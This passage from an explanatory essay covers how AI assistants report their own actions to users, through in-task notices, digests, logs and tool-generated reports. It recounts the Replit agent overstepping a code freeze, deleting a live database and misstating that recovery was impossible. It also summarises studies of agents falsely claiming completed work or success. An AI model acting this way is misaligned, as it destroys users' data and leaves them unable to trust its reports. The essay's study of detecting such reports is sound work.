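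An assistant can often give the user more time to object by changing the order of its work. It could put the hold on Thursday, report it, sort the 400 messages, and only then write an agenda that depends on the date. The user then has several minutes to respond while the assistant keeps working.

When the assistant discovers a mistake itself, it should report it right away rather than wait for the summary. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, an assistant that makes a significant error or causes a side effect the user might not have expected should try to acknowledge the problem immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. If the assistant has invited Dana for the wrong week, the longer it waits to say so, the more likely she is to rearrange something. In Yocco's model message, the assistant admits the error, states what it has already fixed, and links to human support.

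### Where the notice should appear

An assistant can report a choice during the task, in its final summary, in a digest, or in a log that the user opens when needed. The best place depends mainly on how soon the choice becomes hard to reverse.

| Place | Choices it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | Choices that later steps depend on, or that soon become hard to reverse | The hold on Thursday, before the assistant writes an agenda | It interrupts the user, who may not be there |
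| Final summary | The main choices in one errand, if the user can still reverse them hours later | The 400 archived messages | A long task produces a long summary |
| Digest | Many similar choices with a long undo window | Sale notices that the assistant archives every day | It arrives days after the first choice |
| Log | Routine steps, and the detail behind a shorter notice | The full list of 400 messages | The user must already suspect something |

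The assistant can report a choice in more than one of these places. The final summary might give the number of archived messages and link to the log. If the user then asks the assistant to clear out promotions every day, a weekly digest can reveal patterns that are hard to see in daily notices. If the digest lists the same misplaced newsletter five times, the user can see that the assistant is applying a wrong rule rather than making a one-off mistake.

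Shavit and colleagues think it may be particularly important to give users a log, which they call a ledger of actions. They suggest including the agent's reasoning to put each action in context. A log requires less of the user than approval does, so it can cover many more actions without slowing the assistant down. Yocco recommends a timeline that marks each action as successful, in progress or undone. Without the "undone" label, a user who cancelled the Thursday hold and later opened the log might think the call was still on.

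A timeline is less useful to somebody looking for a missing newsletter. They know who sent it but not when the assistant moved it, so they need to search the log by sender.

Few people will read a complete log. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have time to read one, and propose a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions for them. The second system could pick out the entries that belong in the summary. But running a second model of the same size over everything the first produces could double the computation. Reviewing sessions may also require the company to store sensitive data it would otherwise not need to keep.

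The assistant can also put a notice next to the thing it changed, which avoids Microsoft's problem of not knowing which output a correction applies to. With a mail label such as "Archived by assistant, December 3", a user who finds the message can see who archived it and when. The label also records exactly which 400 messages the assistant moved, so it can support undo.

The assistant has to consider who else can see the place where it leaves a note. Guests may be able to read a calendar event's description once the invitation goes out, so a comment that the user prefers to get calls with Dana over with early should go somewhere the guests can't see.

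### ChatGPT's memory

When OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024, ChatGPT could choose details to save during a conversation and disclose this afterward. A short notice, "Memory updated", appeared in the chat, and the user could undo the choice by opening a list of saved memories and deleting any of them.

In April 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, beyond its saved memories. Users could switch this off, but the list of saved memories didn't show what ChatGPT drew from old chats. A user could therefore get an answer shaped by an old conversation without seeing which one.

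Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, came across the effect that May. He gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress the dog in a pelican costume. The new picture had a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background, because ChatGPT had learned from earlier chats that he lived there. Willison objected that he could no longer control what information went into a request. The sign did no harm, and he noticed it because it was visible. If his location had instead changed which products ChatGPT recommended, he might never have known.

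The older notice was easier to design because saving a memory is a single event. Past chats can affect almost any reply, and a notice on every reply would soon become clutter. A better rule would be to mention an old conversation when it changes the result in a way the user didn't ask for. For example, the assistant could say, "I added a sign for Half Moon Bay because you've mentioned living there," which is short and gives the user something specific to reject.

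### ChatGPT's model routing

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sent some messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a model other than the one the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said publicly that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Many of the complaints came from paying subscribers who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model whose conversational style they liked. They objected that OpenAI was replacing it without clearly telling them in the conversation or letting them turn the routing off. Some felt the company was treating adults like children. In early October, OpenAI started sending these messages to an updated version of GPT-5 Instant, a faster model. OpenAI kept the rule that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

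An assistant that reports what it did only on request is at level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The drawback is that people ask only if they already suspect something. A subscriber who found the replies oddly formal might have asked, but not if they blamed their own wording.

A prominent message saying that the system had detected emotional distress could embarrass or upset the user, so there is a reasonable case for discretion. But OpenAI could have disclosed the switch without commenting on the user's state of mind by showing the model's name in small type beside each reply. This would have met only one of the complaints, because users who wanted GPT-4o back needed a way to reverse the choice.

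### Assistants that never finish

The final summary is the natural place to report choices, but some newer assistants have no clear end to their work. OpenAI announced one kind, called dots, at its DevDay conference on September 29, 2026. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes dots as agents that retain context and keep working over time. Each runs on its own cloud computer, so it can continue while the user is away.

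A dot, one of OpenAI's AI agents, can check information that arrives overnight and report the important items in the morning, much like a digest, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI、24時間働くAIエージェント「dots」発表* (2026). Morning is a good time to report news but may be too late to report choices, because if a dot moves the call with Dana at 11 p.m. and reports it at 8 a.m., Dana has nine hours to see the change before the user does. An overnight assistant should do the private part of the work at night and contact other people only after the user has had time to read the morning report. The report should also list the assistant's choices separately from the news, or the user may miss a moved meeting among 15 items about other people's email.

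When one of OpenAI's dots has no assigned task, it does what the company calls proactive research through read-only connections, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). During this research it can't send messages or take other actions without permission, so there is nothing to undo and the report can wait.

Dots leave some other work for the user to review. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices an unsent invoice and prepares it for approval. Changing passwords and permanently deleting data require explicit consent, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus plan in December 2026. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Plus users in the US also gained access to Wallet, which completes purchases within ChatGPT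 with the user's approval.

Users can set further rules that sort a dot's actions into three groups: those it may take independently, those that need approval, and those it may never take. After-the-fact notices matter most for the first group, but users may want to hear about some of these actions sooner than others. Somebody might let a dot archive promotions and reschedule meetings, but want a weekly digest of the archiving and an immediate message about any rescheduling. A reporting setting beside each permission would let them choose. Yocco comes close to this with separate controls for different kinds of task. The highest setting lets an assistant act alone on approved tasks and notify the user afterwards.

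Where the notice appears also matters more when people can reach the same assistant in several places. Users can talk to a dot in ChatGPT, Slack or Teams. If a user asks in a shared Slack channel for the call with Dana, the assistant might reply there. But if it explained that the user has a clinic appointment on Tuesday, the whole team would see that. It could post only the time in the channel and send the reasons privately.

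Dots also learn the user's work and preferences, so one wrong inference can affect many later choices. Microsoft recommends that systems learn from corrections, since correcting a system repeatedly can take more effort than doing the task oneself. But a correction can have more than one explanation. A user who moves the call from Thursday at ten to Friday at three may dislike mornings, or may have a dentist's appointment that Thursday. If the assistant concludes that the user dislikes mornings, it has made another choice for them. It could report that conclusion the next time it matters by saying, "I chose the afternoon because you moved your last morning call." The user can then correct the inference as well as the time.

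## Can the user rely on the assistant's account of what it did?

The sample notices so far have contained no errors. A user who reads that the assistant archived 400 emails and deleted none will usually believe it, because checking would take longer than sorting the emails by hand. If the notice is wrong, the user may never look for the mistake.

A notice can go wrong in four ways, shown here with invented examples from the email errand:

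| Fault | What the notice says | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a choice | "I archived 400 promotional emails." | The assistant also unsubscribed the user from 30 newsletters |
| It claims an action that didn't happen | "I checked both calendars." | Dana's calendar failed to load, so the assistant checked only the user's |
| It gives a false reason | "I chose Thursday at ten because it was the earliest time." | The assistant copied the time of the last call with Dana |
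| It misdescribes the undo path | "Nobody can recover the emails I deleted." | The emails will stay in the trash for 30 days |

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was experimenting with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had told it to show him every proposed change first, according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission. Lemkin also accused it of inventing reports and user data to cover up the damage.

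In a July 19 post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Replit credited its checkpoints. Both accounts are consistent with Lemkin running the rollback himself.

The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature as covering "any database changes". The same description refers to the user's "development environment", and Lemkin had lost a live database, so a careful reader might still have been unsure whether rollback would restore it, but would have had a good reason to try.

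Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a planning-only mode. A spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* said that the agent had "hallucinated" its claim that the data couldn't be recovered, and that Replit had since made it search the company's documentation. Outsiders can't confirm that explanation, but it is plausible, because telling a user that the data is gone forever is an odd way to hide a mistake. It doesn't explain the data that Lemkin said the agent had invented.

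Vanlightly points out that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. If he had believed the agent, he might have let the backups expire or started to rebuild the database by hand, and a later rollback could have destroyed that work. A wrong statement about undo can therefore make a reversible error permanent. In the worked example, users who believe a false "this can't be undone" lose as much time on average as if there were no undo path.

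The opposite mistake is dangerous too. A user who reads "you can move these emails back at any time" has no reason to hurry, and may miss the deadline for recovering them if they are actually in the trash.

Searching the documentation corrects mistakes about how a product works in general, but the assistant also needs to look at the system itself to find out whether this particular database has a backup. If it finds nothing, it should say where it looked, as in "I found no backup in your account, but Replit's support team may have one," which also gives the user something to try.

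### How often reports are wrong

Most measurements come from coding agents, because they leave detailed logs that researchers can compare with the final reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for 5,115 real sessions and found that the reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the agents' actions on average. Most of the omissions may be harmless, since few users want to hear about every file an agent opened, but the study didn't separate important choices from routine steps.

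More worryingly, its other main result is that the further an agent departed from its announced plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. An assistant that planned to check both calendars and then couldn't open Dana's might still report that it had checked both. The measure sorts actions into only six types, so it shows a tendency but doesn't identify particular false statements.

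In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of false statement directly by asking 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report the scope of their review. Every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. A program checked the logs and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

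In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. A separate AI model graded the reports from these runs and found that 52.8 percent claimed a complete review, 27.5 percent didn't mention the gap, and 19.6 percent disclosed it. The share that falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

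Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. But the researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims, so their rates may apply better to sorting 400 emails than to booking one call.

Reports from ordinary work are also often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that 37 percent of 435 reports from real sessions contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a mean of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time and a median of 5.6.

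*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and falsely claimed success in 616 of those failures, which is 36 percent of the failures but 6 percent of all conversations. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. This share was 3 percent on the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, but Advani cautions that other differences between the tasks might explain the low rate.

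Agents rarely correct a false report on their own. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. About 23 percent involved an inaccurate report, and that share grew over time even though such episodes became less frequent overall. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 3 percent of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed. Tang, Yang and Kraishan all used the same public collection of coding sessions, so their studies aren't fully independent.

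An assistant's admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than its claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. The record contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to be finished. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that users should focus their checking on claims of completion.

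None of these studies measures how often assistants give users wrong information about undo. The closest figures come from *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts failures that users reported. An agent misdescribed its tools or abilities in 3.1 percent of these failures and its actions in 10.3 percent. Because the percentages cover only reported failures, they don't show how often agents' accounts are wrong in ordinary use.

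Developers also test for false reports and publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flaws in code unreported. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for later Claude models include scores for false claims of completion, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems it found in coding work. A model can improve on its predecessors and still often give misleading reports. Opus 5 had the lowest rate in Smyth and colleagues' test, at 59 percent of incomplete runs.

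### Error and deception

To show that a model's false report was a lie, researchers would need evidence that the model had the correct information and meant to mislead the user. A log can show that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, but not why it made the claim. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without reference to intent.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible for these false claims, though they didn't test this. If a grader can see the report but not whether the work was done, training rewards a convincing report either way. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by o3, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48 percent of the runs where the review was incomplete.

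Some false statements fall between an honest mistake and a lie. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases of Opus 5 confidently giving answers it was unsure about. That finding concerns answers rather than reports of actions, but the same habit could lead an assistant to say "I sent the invitation" when it only thinks the invitation probably went out.

The right fix for an inaccurate account depends on its cause. Better documentation can help an agent that lacks a fact, as Replit hoped, but it won't help much if training has taught the agent to sound as if it has finished the task.

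### Checking a stated reason

A log is even less useful for checking why an assistant acted as it did. A user could confirm from the Replit agent's log that it ran the database commands, but not that it "panicked". Earlier research cited by Smyth and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its answer.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily better evidence either. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, it tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

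A developer can test the assistant's stated reason for a choice by changing the facts it depends on. Suppose the assistant says it chose Thursday at ten because that was the earliest free time. The developer can free up Wednesday afternoon in a copy of the calendar and run the task again. If the assistant still picks Thursday, the stated reason was false or incomplete. The developer has to repeat the test, because models can choose differently each time and one run is weak evidence.

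Users can't run this test on every notice, but even a false reason gives them a rule to correct for next time.

### Writing the report from tool records

The most direct way to prevent false claims about what the assistant did is to stop asking the model to list its actions. The software that runs the assistant's tools can record every call and its result. When the task ends, ordinary code picks out the calls that changed something and uses fixed templates to turn them into sentences. The model writes only the explanation, which appears separately.

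| What the tool record contains | What the software writes |
|---|---|
| A request to archive 400 emails, with 398 successes and 2 failures | "Archived 398 emails. The other 2 are still in your inbox." |
| A private event created for Thursday, 10:00 to 10:30 | "Added a private hold on Thursday from 10:00 to 10:30." |
| No request to delete anything | "Deleted no emails." |

A model might easily have reported all 400. The last line is reliable only if the record covers every action, including those of any other agents the assistant used.

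The same approach can prevent false statements about undo. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that companies should use fixed scripts for critical steps. Besides recording each change, a script can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it. The notice can then take its undo instructions from that file.

A complete list of the assistant's actions would often be too long, since the median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data had 59 actions. But only about one action in 310 matched their pattern for irreversible commands, so the software could always list those and group the rest.

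How much this helps depends on what the agent reports. It would work well against the false claims of a complete review, because the software could list the files that the agent opened. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that few false claims are of this kind. They classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Only 3.8 percent misstated what the agent had done, while 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. A list of its actions would have been accurate even though the user didn't have the requested change.

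An assistant can catch some of these errors by checking the result after it acts, for example by rereading the calendar after sending Dana's invitation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the interface mark any claimed outcome that has no such check in the log.

A second model can also compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60 percent. Advani had much less success with older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because confident wording often affected their judgments. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the checking method may not be the only reason for the better result.

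Even a perfect tool record shows only what the assistant did. It shows a hold on Thursday at ten, and perhaps the calendar search that found four other free times, but not whether the assistant considered them. The newsletters it decided to leave in the inbox may not appear at all. Software could compare each tool call with the user's request and list the details the user never gave, such as the scheduled call's start time and length. But the comparison would not reveal that the assistant had to decide what "clear out" meant. The record would contain 400 requests to archive an email, and the user would still depend on the assistant to mention that it had considered deleting the emails.

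## When does telling the user cost more than it is worth?

An accurate report can still waste the user's time. After the email errand, an assistant could report that it sorted the messages oldest first, skipped a duplicate sale notice, and booked 30 minutes for the call because that is the calendar's default length. Few users want to read any of this, and those who read it may pay less attention to the line about Dana's invitation.

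### The value of a notice

A notice saves the user time only if the assistant made a mistake, the user catches it because of the notice, and undo can still prevent some of the loss. The user spends the reading time whether or not there was a mistake. The average value of a notice is therefore:

Value = e × (n₁ − n₀) × L − r

Here e is the probability that the choice is wrong. The chance that the user notices an error in time is n₁ with a notice and n₀ without one. L is the loss that undo prevents, and r is the time it takes to read the notice.

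Most of the invented figures below come from the earlier worked example, in which 5 percent of choices are wrong and undo cuts the loss from 600 seconds to 30. If a 3-second notice raises the chance that the user catches an error in time from 20 percent to 80, it is worth:

0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 570 − 3 = 14.1 seconds

On these figures, the user loses an average of 24.3 seconds when the assistant acts without telling them, 20 when it asks first, and 10.2 when it acts and tells them. An assistant that can't send a notice should therefore ask before acting.

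If a more trivial choice has a 1 percent error rate and undo saves only 30 seconds, the same 3-second notice wastes 2.8 seconds on average. Twenty such notices a day would waste nearly a minute.

| Situation | Calculation | Value of the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The time of Dana's call | 0.05 × 0.6 × 570 − 3 | 14.1 seconds |
| A trivial choice | 0.01 × 0.6 × 30 − 3 | −2.8 seconds |
| Dana's call, if the user would catch 75 percent of errors anyway by looking at the calendar | 0.05 × 0.05 × 570 − 3 | −1.6 seconds |
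| Dana's call, if the notice also breaks the user's concentration for 20 seconds | 0.05 × 0.6 × 570 − 23 | −5.9 seconds |
| Dana's call, if nothing can reduce the loss any more | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0 − 3 | −3 seconds |

The third row is a reason to say less about choices the user will see anyway and more about hidden ones, such as an email moved out of the inbox. The last row looks wrong because the formula counts only the time that undo saves, and there are other reasons to tell users about a choice. If the assistant has sent Dana to the wrong building and she is already there, most users would want to know, even though they can no longer prevent the loss.

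### How trivial notices affect important ones

The formula also treats each notice as if it arrived alone. A user who has just dismissed nine pointless notices may well dismiss the tenth, which happens to be about Dana's invitation. Suppose the trivial notices cut the chance that the user catches an error in the important choice from 0.8 to 0.4. Acting and telling then costs an average of:

0.05 × (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 600) + 3 = 21.6 seconds

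The trivial notices have added 11.4 seconds to the average time the user loses on the important choice, on top of the time wasted on the notices themselves. Asking takes 20 seconds, so acting first is no longer the better option.

The drop to 0.4 is invented. Research on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, supports the direction of the drop more than its size. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to repeated warnings declined, although it partly recovered between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings shown when people install phone apps. People heeded these warnings less over time, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

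People may start to ignore an assistant's notices even sooner than they ignore security warnings, because a warning makes them stop before they act, while a notice usually requires nothing from them. Varying the design of the notices might slow this down, but it would also make the trivial ones harder to ignore.

Unvarying messages also worked poorly with a different kind of assistant. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025) compares an assistant that reminds people of their stated goal when they get distracted with a simple reminder that doesn't respond to what they are doing. Several participants said they overlooked or ignored the simple reminder. Users will probably do the same with an assistant's "All done!" message if it is identical after every task.

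Medicine has had this problem for longer. *Project Hermes* (2026), a paper on a system for checking health predictions from wearable devices, cites research in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug-interaction warnings and other alerts. As with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high rate doesn't by itself prove inattention. But a clinician who has overridden dozens of irrelevant alerts has little reason to expect the next one to matter.

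*PersoNo* (2025) cites earlier research finding that recent interactions with a sender strongly influence whether someone checks that sender's next alert immediately. All of an assistant's notices come from the same sender, so a run of trivial ones could make the user slower to open the one about Dana.

Some users will go further and switch notices off. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) compares messages that an AI agent selected and timed with messages that followed fixed rules, over eight weeks in a financial app. The agent's messages led to 21 percent fewer unsubscriptions, and a lower volume of messages didn't explain the difference. Unsubscriptions from the rule-based messages jumped whenever a campaign sent a burst of them. These were campaign messages, which people have less reason to keep than reports about their own mailbox. Still, the result suggests that an assistant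 should avoid sending several notices at once, even if each would be worth reading on its own.

### Interruptions and batches

Like a question, a notice can disrupt a busy user for longer than it takes to read. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke tested this with 48 people, mostly German university students. Participants played a human resources manager and answered 12 emails in each of three conditions. In one condition, nobody disturbed them. In the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions they had to answer at once. The questions were on the same subject as the emails in one of these conditions and on an unrelated subject in the other.

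Interrupted participants finished the emails in about 20.5 minutes, not counting the interruptions, compared with 22.8 minutes for undisturbed work. They made no more mistakes and wrote slightly shorter emails. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Questions on the same subject as the emails were no less stressful than unrelated ones.

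An assistant's notices would probably raise stress less than the interruptions in the experiment did, because they rarely need an immediate answer and shouldn't arrive every two minutes. But the experiment does show that time alone is a poor measure of interruptions, since a designer who looked only at time might conclude that the interruptions had helped.

The assistant can avoid some of the harm by waiting until the user is between tasks. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which random interruptions increased time pressure, effort and frustration, but interruptions between tasks did not. An assistant that sees its user typing could hold the notice about Dana until they pause, provided enough of the hour before her invitation remains.

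Even an unobtrusive notice can cause problems for people who use screen readers. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), one blind or low-vision programmer complained that a coding assistant's status notices were so brief that missing one left them unsure what had happened. Another had to replay a sentence because a progress notice had cut it off. Saving notices silently in a list to read later would suit both better.

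Fitz and colleagues also ran their own randomized trial of phone notifications. After a week of normal use, they assigned participants in India to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, a batch every hour, three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or none. Everyone could still open an app to check for messages. The table gives average scores for the 237 people who completed the study. A higher score means more of the problem.

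| Measure | As usual | Every hour | Three a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 6.82 | 6.53 | 5.49 | 7.02 |
| Inattention | 2.52 | 2.40 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| Anxiety | 3.95 | 4.16 | 4.14 | 4.57 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Getting notifications in three batches a day, rather than as they arrived, reduced stress and inattention, although people felt more strongly that they were missing something. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but otherwise made little difference. Getting no notifications raised anxiety without improving attention.

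The trial has some weaknesses. Fitz and colleagues excluded 108 participants who completed too few surveys. They also measured about two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The trial covered every app on the phone, including messages from friends. An assistant's notices are only a small part of that stream, so batching them alone would probably have a smaller effect. The participants without notifications probably worried about missing messages from people, and few users would worry in the same way about an archived sale notice. But those participants became more anxious even though they could check their apps whenever they liked, so a log that the user has to remember to open may reassure users less than its designers expect.

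### Whether fuller disclosure works

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, give a broader reason to say less. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. People skip the loan terms, privacy policies and consent forms, or read them without understanding them, or understand them and decide as they would have anyway. Each new disclosure also competes with all the others for attention.

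A small experiment with an AI agent partly supports them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. For half the tasks, they saw an ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the rest, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

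Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the list, taking about 230 seconds compared with 271 without it. But overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the list and 73 percent without. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the list, at 4.8 on a 7-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. Some justified their decisions by saying that the agent's requirements and assumptions made sense. The list also showed a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had classified as met, including some that weren't, which may have added to the false confidence.

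These figures are uncertain because only 12 people took part. Many participants also had time to redo the task themselves in a browser, so the list could improve their accuracy less than it could a busy user's.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of disclosure, showing users what the result would have been if the agent had made other reasonable choices. This did change what people concluded. In the paper's opening example, a teacher asks an agent to price aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. Its price is correct on that assumption, the teacher's checks find nothing wrong, and the school has to pay a surcharge at the door.

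They tested the idea on 48 people with some training in statistics, who saw either a single analysis of a dataset or several analyses based on different choices. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Participants who saw several gave extreme results less weight, by 0.28 on a scale where 0 means ignoring a result and 1 means adopting it fully. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative model or set of variables, which suggests that people rarely think of the options an agent passed over.

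Participants also spent an extra 138 seconds reviewing the display and found the task harder. If the assistant erred 5 percent of the time and the display raised the chance of noticing an error by 60 percentage points, each undo would have to save 4,600 seconds, or about 77 minutes, to make up for the extra review time. Grunde-McLaughlin and Reif's team likewise recommend other approaches when a mismatch with the user's wishes would matter little. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought only small and uncertain further gains, so a notice about Dana's call might mention only one or two of the other free times.

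Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies less strongly to one line about a meeting than to a loan agreement. The user understands their own calendar and can change the time with a button. The assistant can also leave out a notice that isn't worth reading, which a company bound by a disclosure law can't do. But their point that disclosures compete with each other applies fully to an assistant that makes hundreds of choices a day. A rule requiring it to report every choice would probably fail for the reasons they give.

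### Disclosure and trust

Telling people things may also make them trust the teller less. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less than people who don't. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* summarizes their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which trust fell by 16, 18 and 20 percent in three of the settings. Trust fell further when someone else exposed a person's AI use.

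The experiments are weak evidence that an assistant's notices would reduce the user's trust in it. Participants judged a person or an organization that had used AI, but somebody who asks an assistant to sort their email already knows that AI is doing the work. Glessmer (2025), an academic, reports on her blog that the research found people trusted an autonomous AI agent more than a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether the work was typical, committed and authentic, which mostly concern a person who has handed over their own job.

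The amount of detail may also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in news articles, concludes that not every disclosure lowers trust and that readers' wish for transparency has to be weighed against their trust in the article.

The research is more relevant to Dana. If her invitation includes the line "Arranged by an AI assistant", she may think the user couldn't be bothered to write. If it doesn't and she finds out later, she may think even less of the user. In their account for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann warn that being found out erodes trust more than disclosing the use of AI does, and say it is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common. Because the user's reputation is at stake, the assistant should let the user decide what to tell Dana about its role.

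### Reasons to tell that the formula leaves out

Even if a notice saves no time, users may have a right to know what an assistant did in their name. A log is usually said to satisfy this right because the user can look up any choice, and it does for something like the order in which the assistant sorted the mail. But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, gives human agents a duty to pass on facts that the person they act for would want to know, as well as a duty to keep accounts of that person's money and property. These rules weren't written for software, but they suggest that a log isn't enough for a fact the user would obviously want to know, such as the wrong building in Dana's invitation.

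Users seem to value being able to work out afterwards what happened. In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared about this and about whether they could undo an agent's action. The paper recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user.

The formula also leaves out effects on people other than the user. Suppose a bad meeting time wastes 30 seconds of the user's time and 600 of Dana's, and the user could prevent both losses by responding to the notice. On average, the notice loses 2.1 seconds if we count only the user's time, but saves 15.9 if we also count Dana's.

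The assistant shouldn't rely on Dana to raise any problem herself, because she can do that only after the invitation reaches her, while the user can stop it before then. She also never agreed to let the assistant manage her time. An assistant should therefore include other people's losses in L, even if the user would have ignored them.

A trivial error becomes more serious if the assistant keeps repeating it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the assistant has adopted a bad rule that misplaces one newsletter a week, and finding the newsletter takes the user 30 seconds each time. Over 50 weeks the rule wastes 1,500 seconds. A 5-second notice about the rule, which raises the chance of noticing it by 0.6, is worth:

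0.05 × 0.6 × 1,500 − 5 = 40 seconds

This is a good reason to report the rule once, but not every time the assistant uses it. Fifty weekly notices of 3 seconds each would take 150 seconds to read. Even if they guaranteed that the user caught a bad rule in the first week, they would save at most 75 seconds on average.

The hardest problem for the formula is that it relies on the assistant's own estimates. The assistant's choices look trivial to it, and when it is confidently wrong, it will underestimate e in the cases where a notice is most useful. If it puts the chance of a bad meeting time at 0.1 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, it will calculate that a notice loses 2.7 seconds and stay silent, when the notice would actually save 14.1 seconds.

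*Just Do It!?* (2025) has an example from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The instruction to share some notes indicated that the user knew the recipient only slightly. The model left the sharing setting on its default, "Full Access", and sent them. The setting might have seemed like a technical detail that nobody needed to hear about, but it let a near-stranger do whatever full access allows. (The provider may also have its own reasons to prefer that users hear about some choices and not others.)

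The assistant knows more about each choice than anyone else, and the user can't review every one. But the user or developer can decide in advance which kinds of choice the assistant must always report, however confident it is. Obvious candidates are payments, permanent deletions, messages to other people and changes to who can see something.

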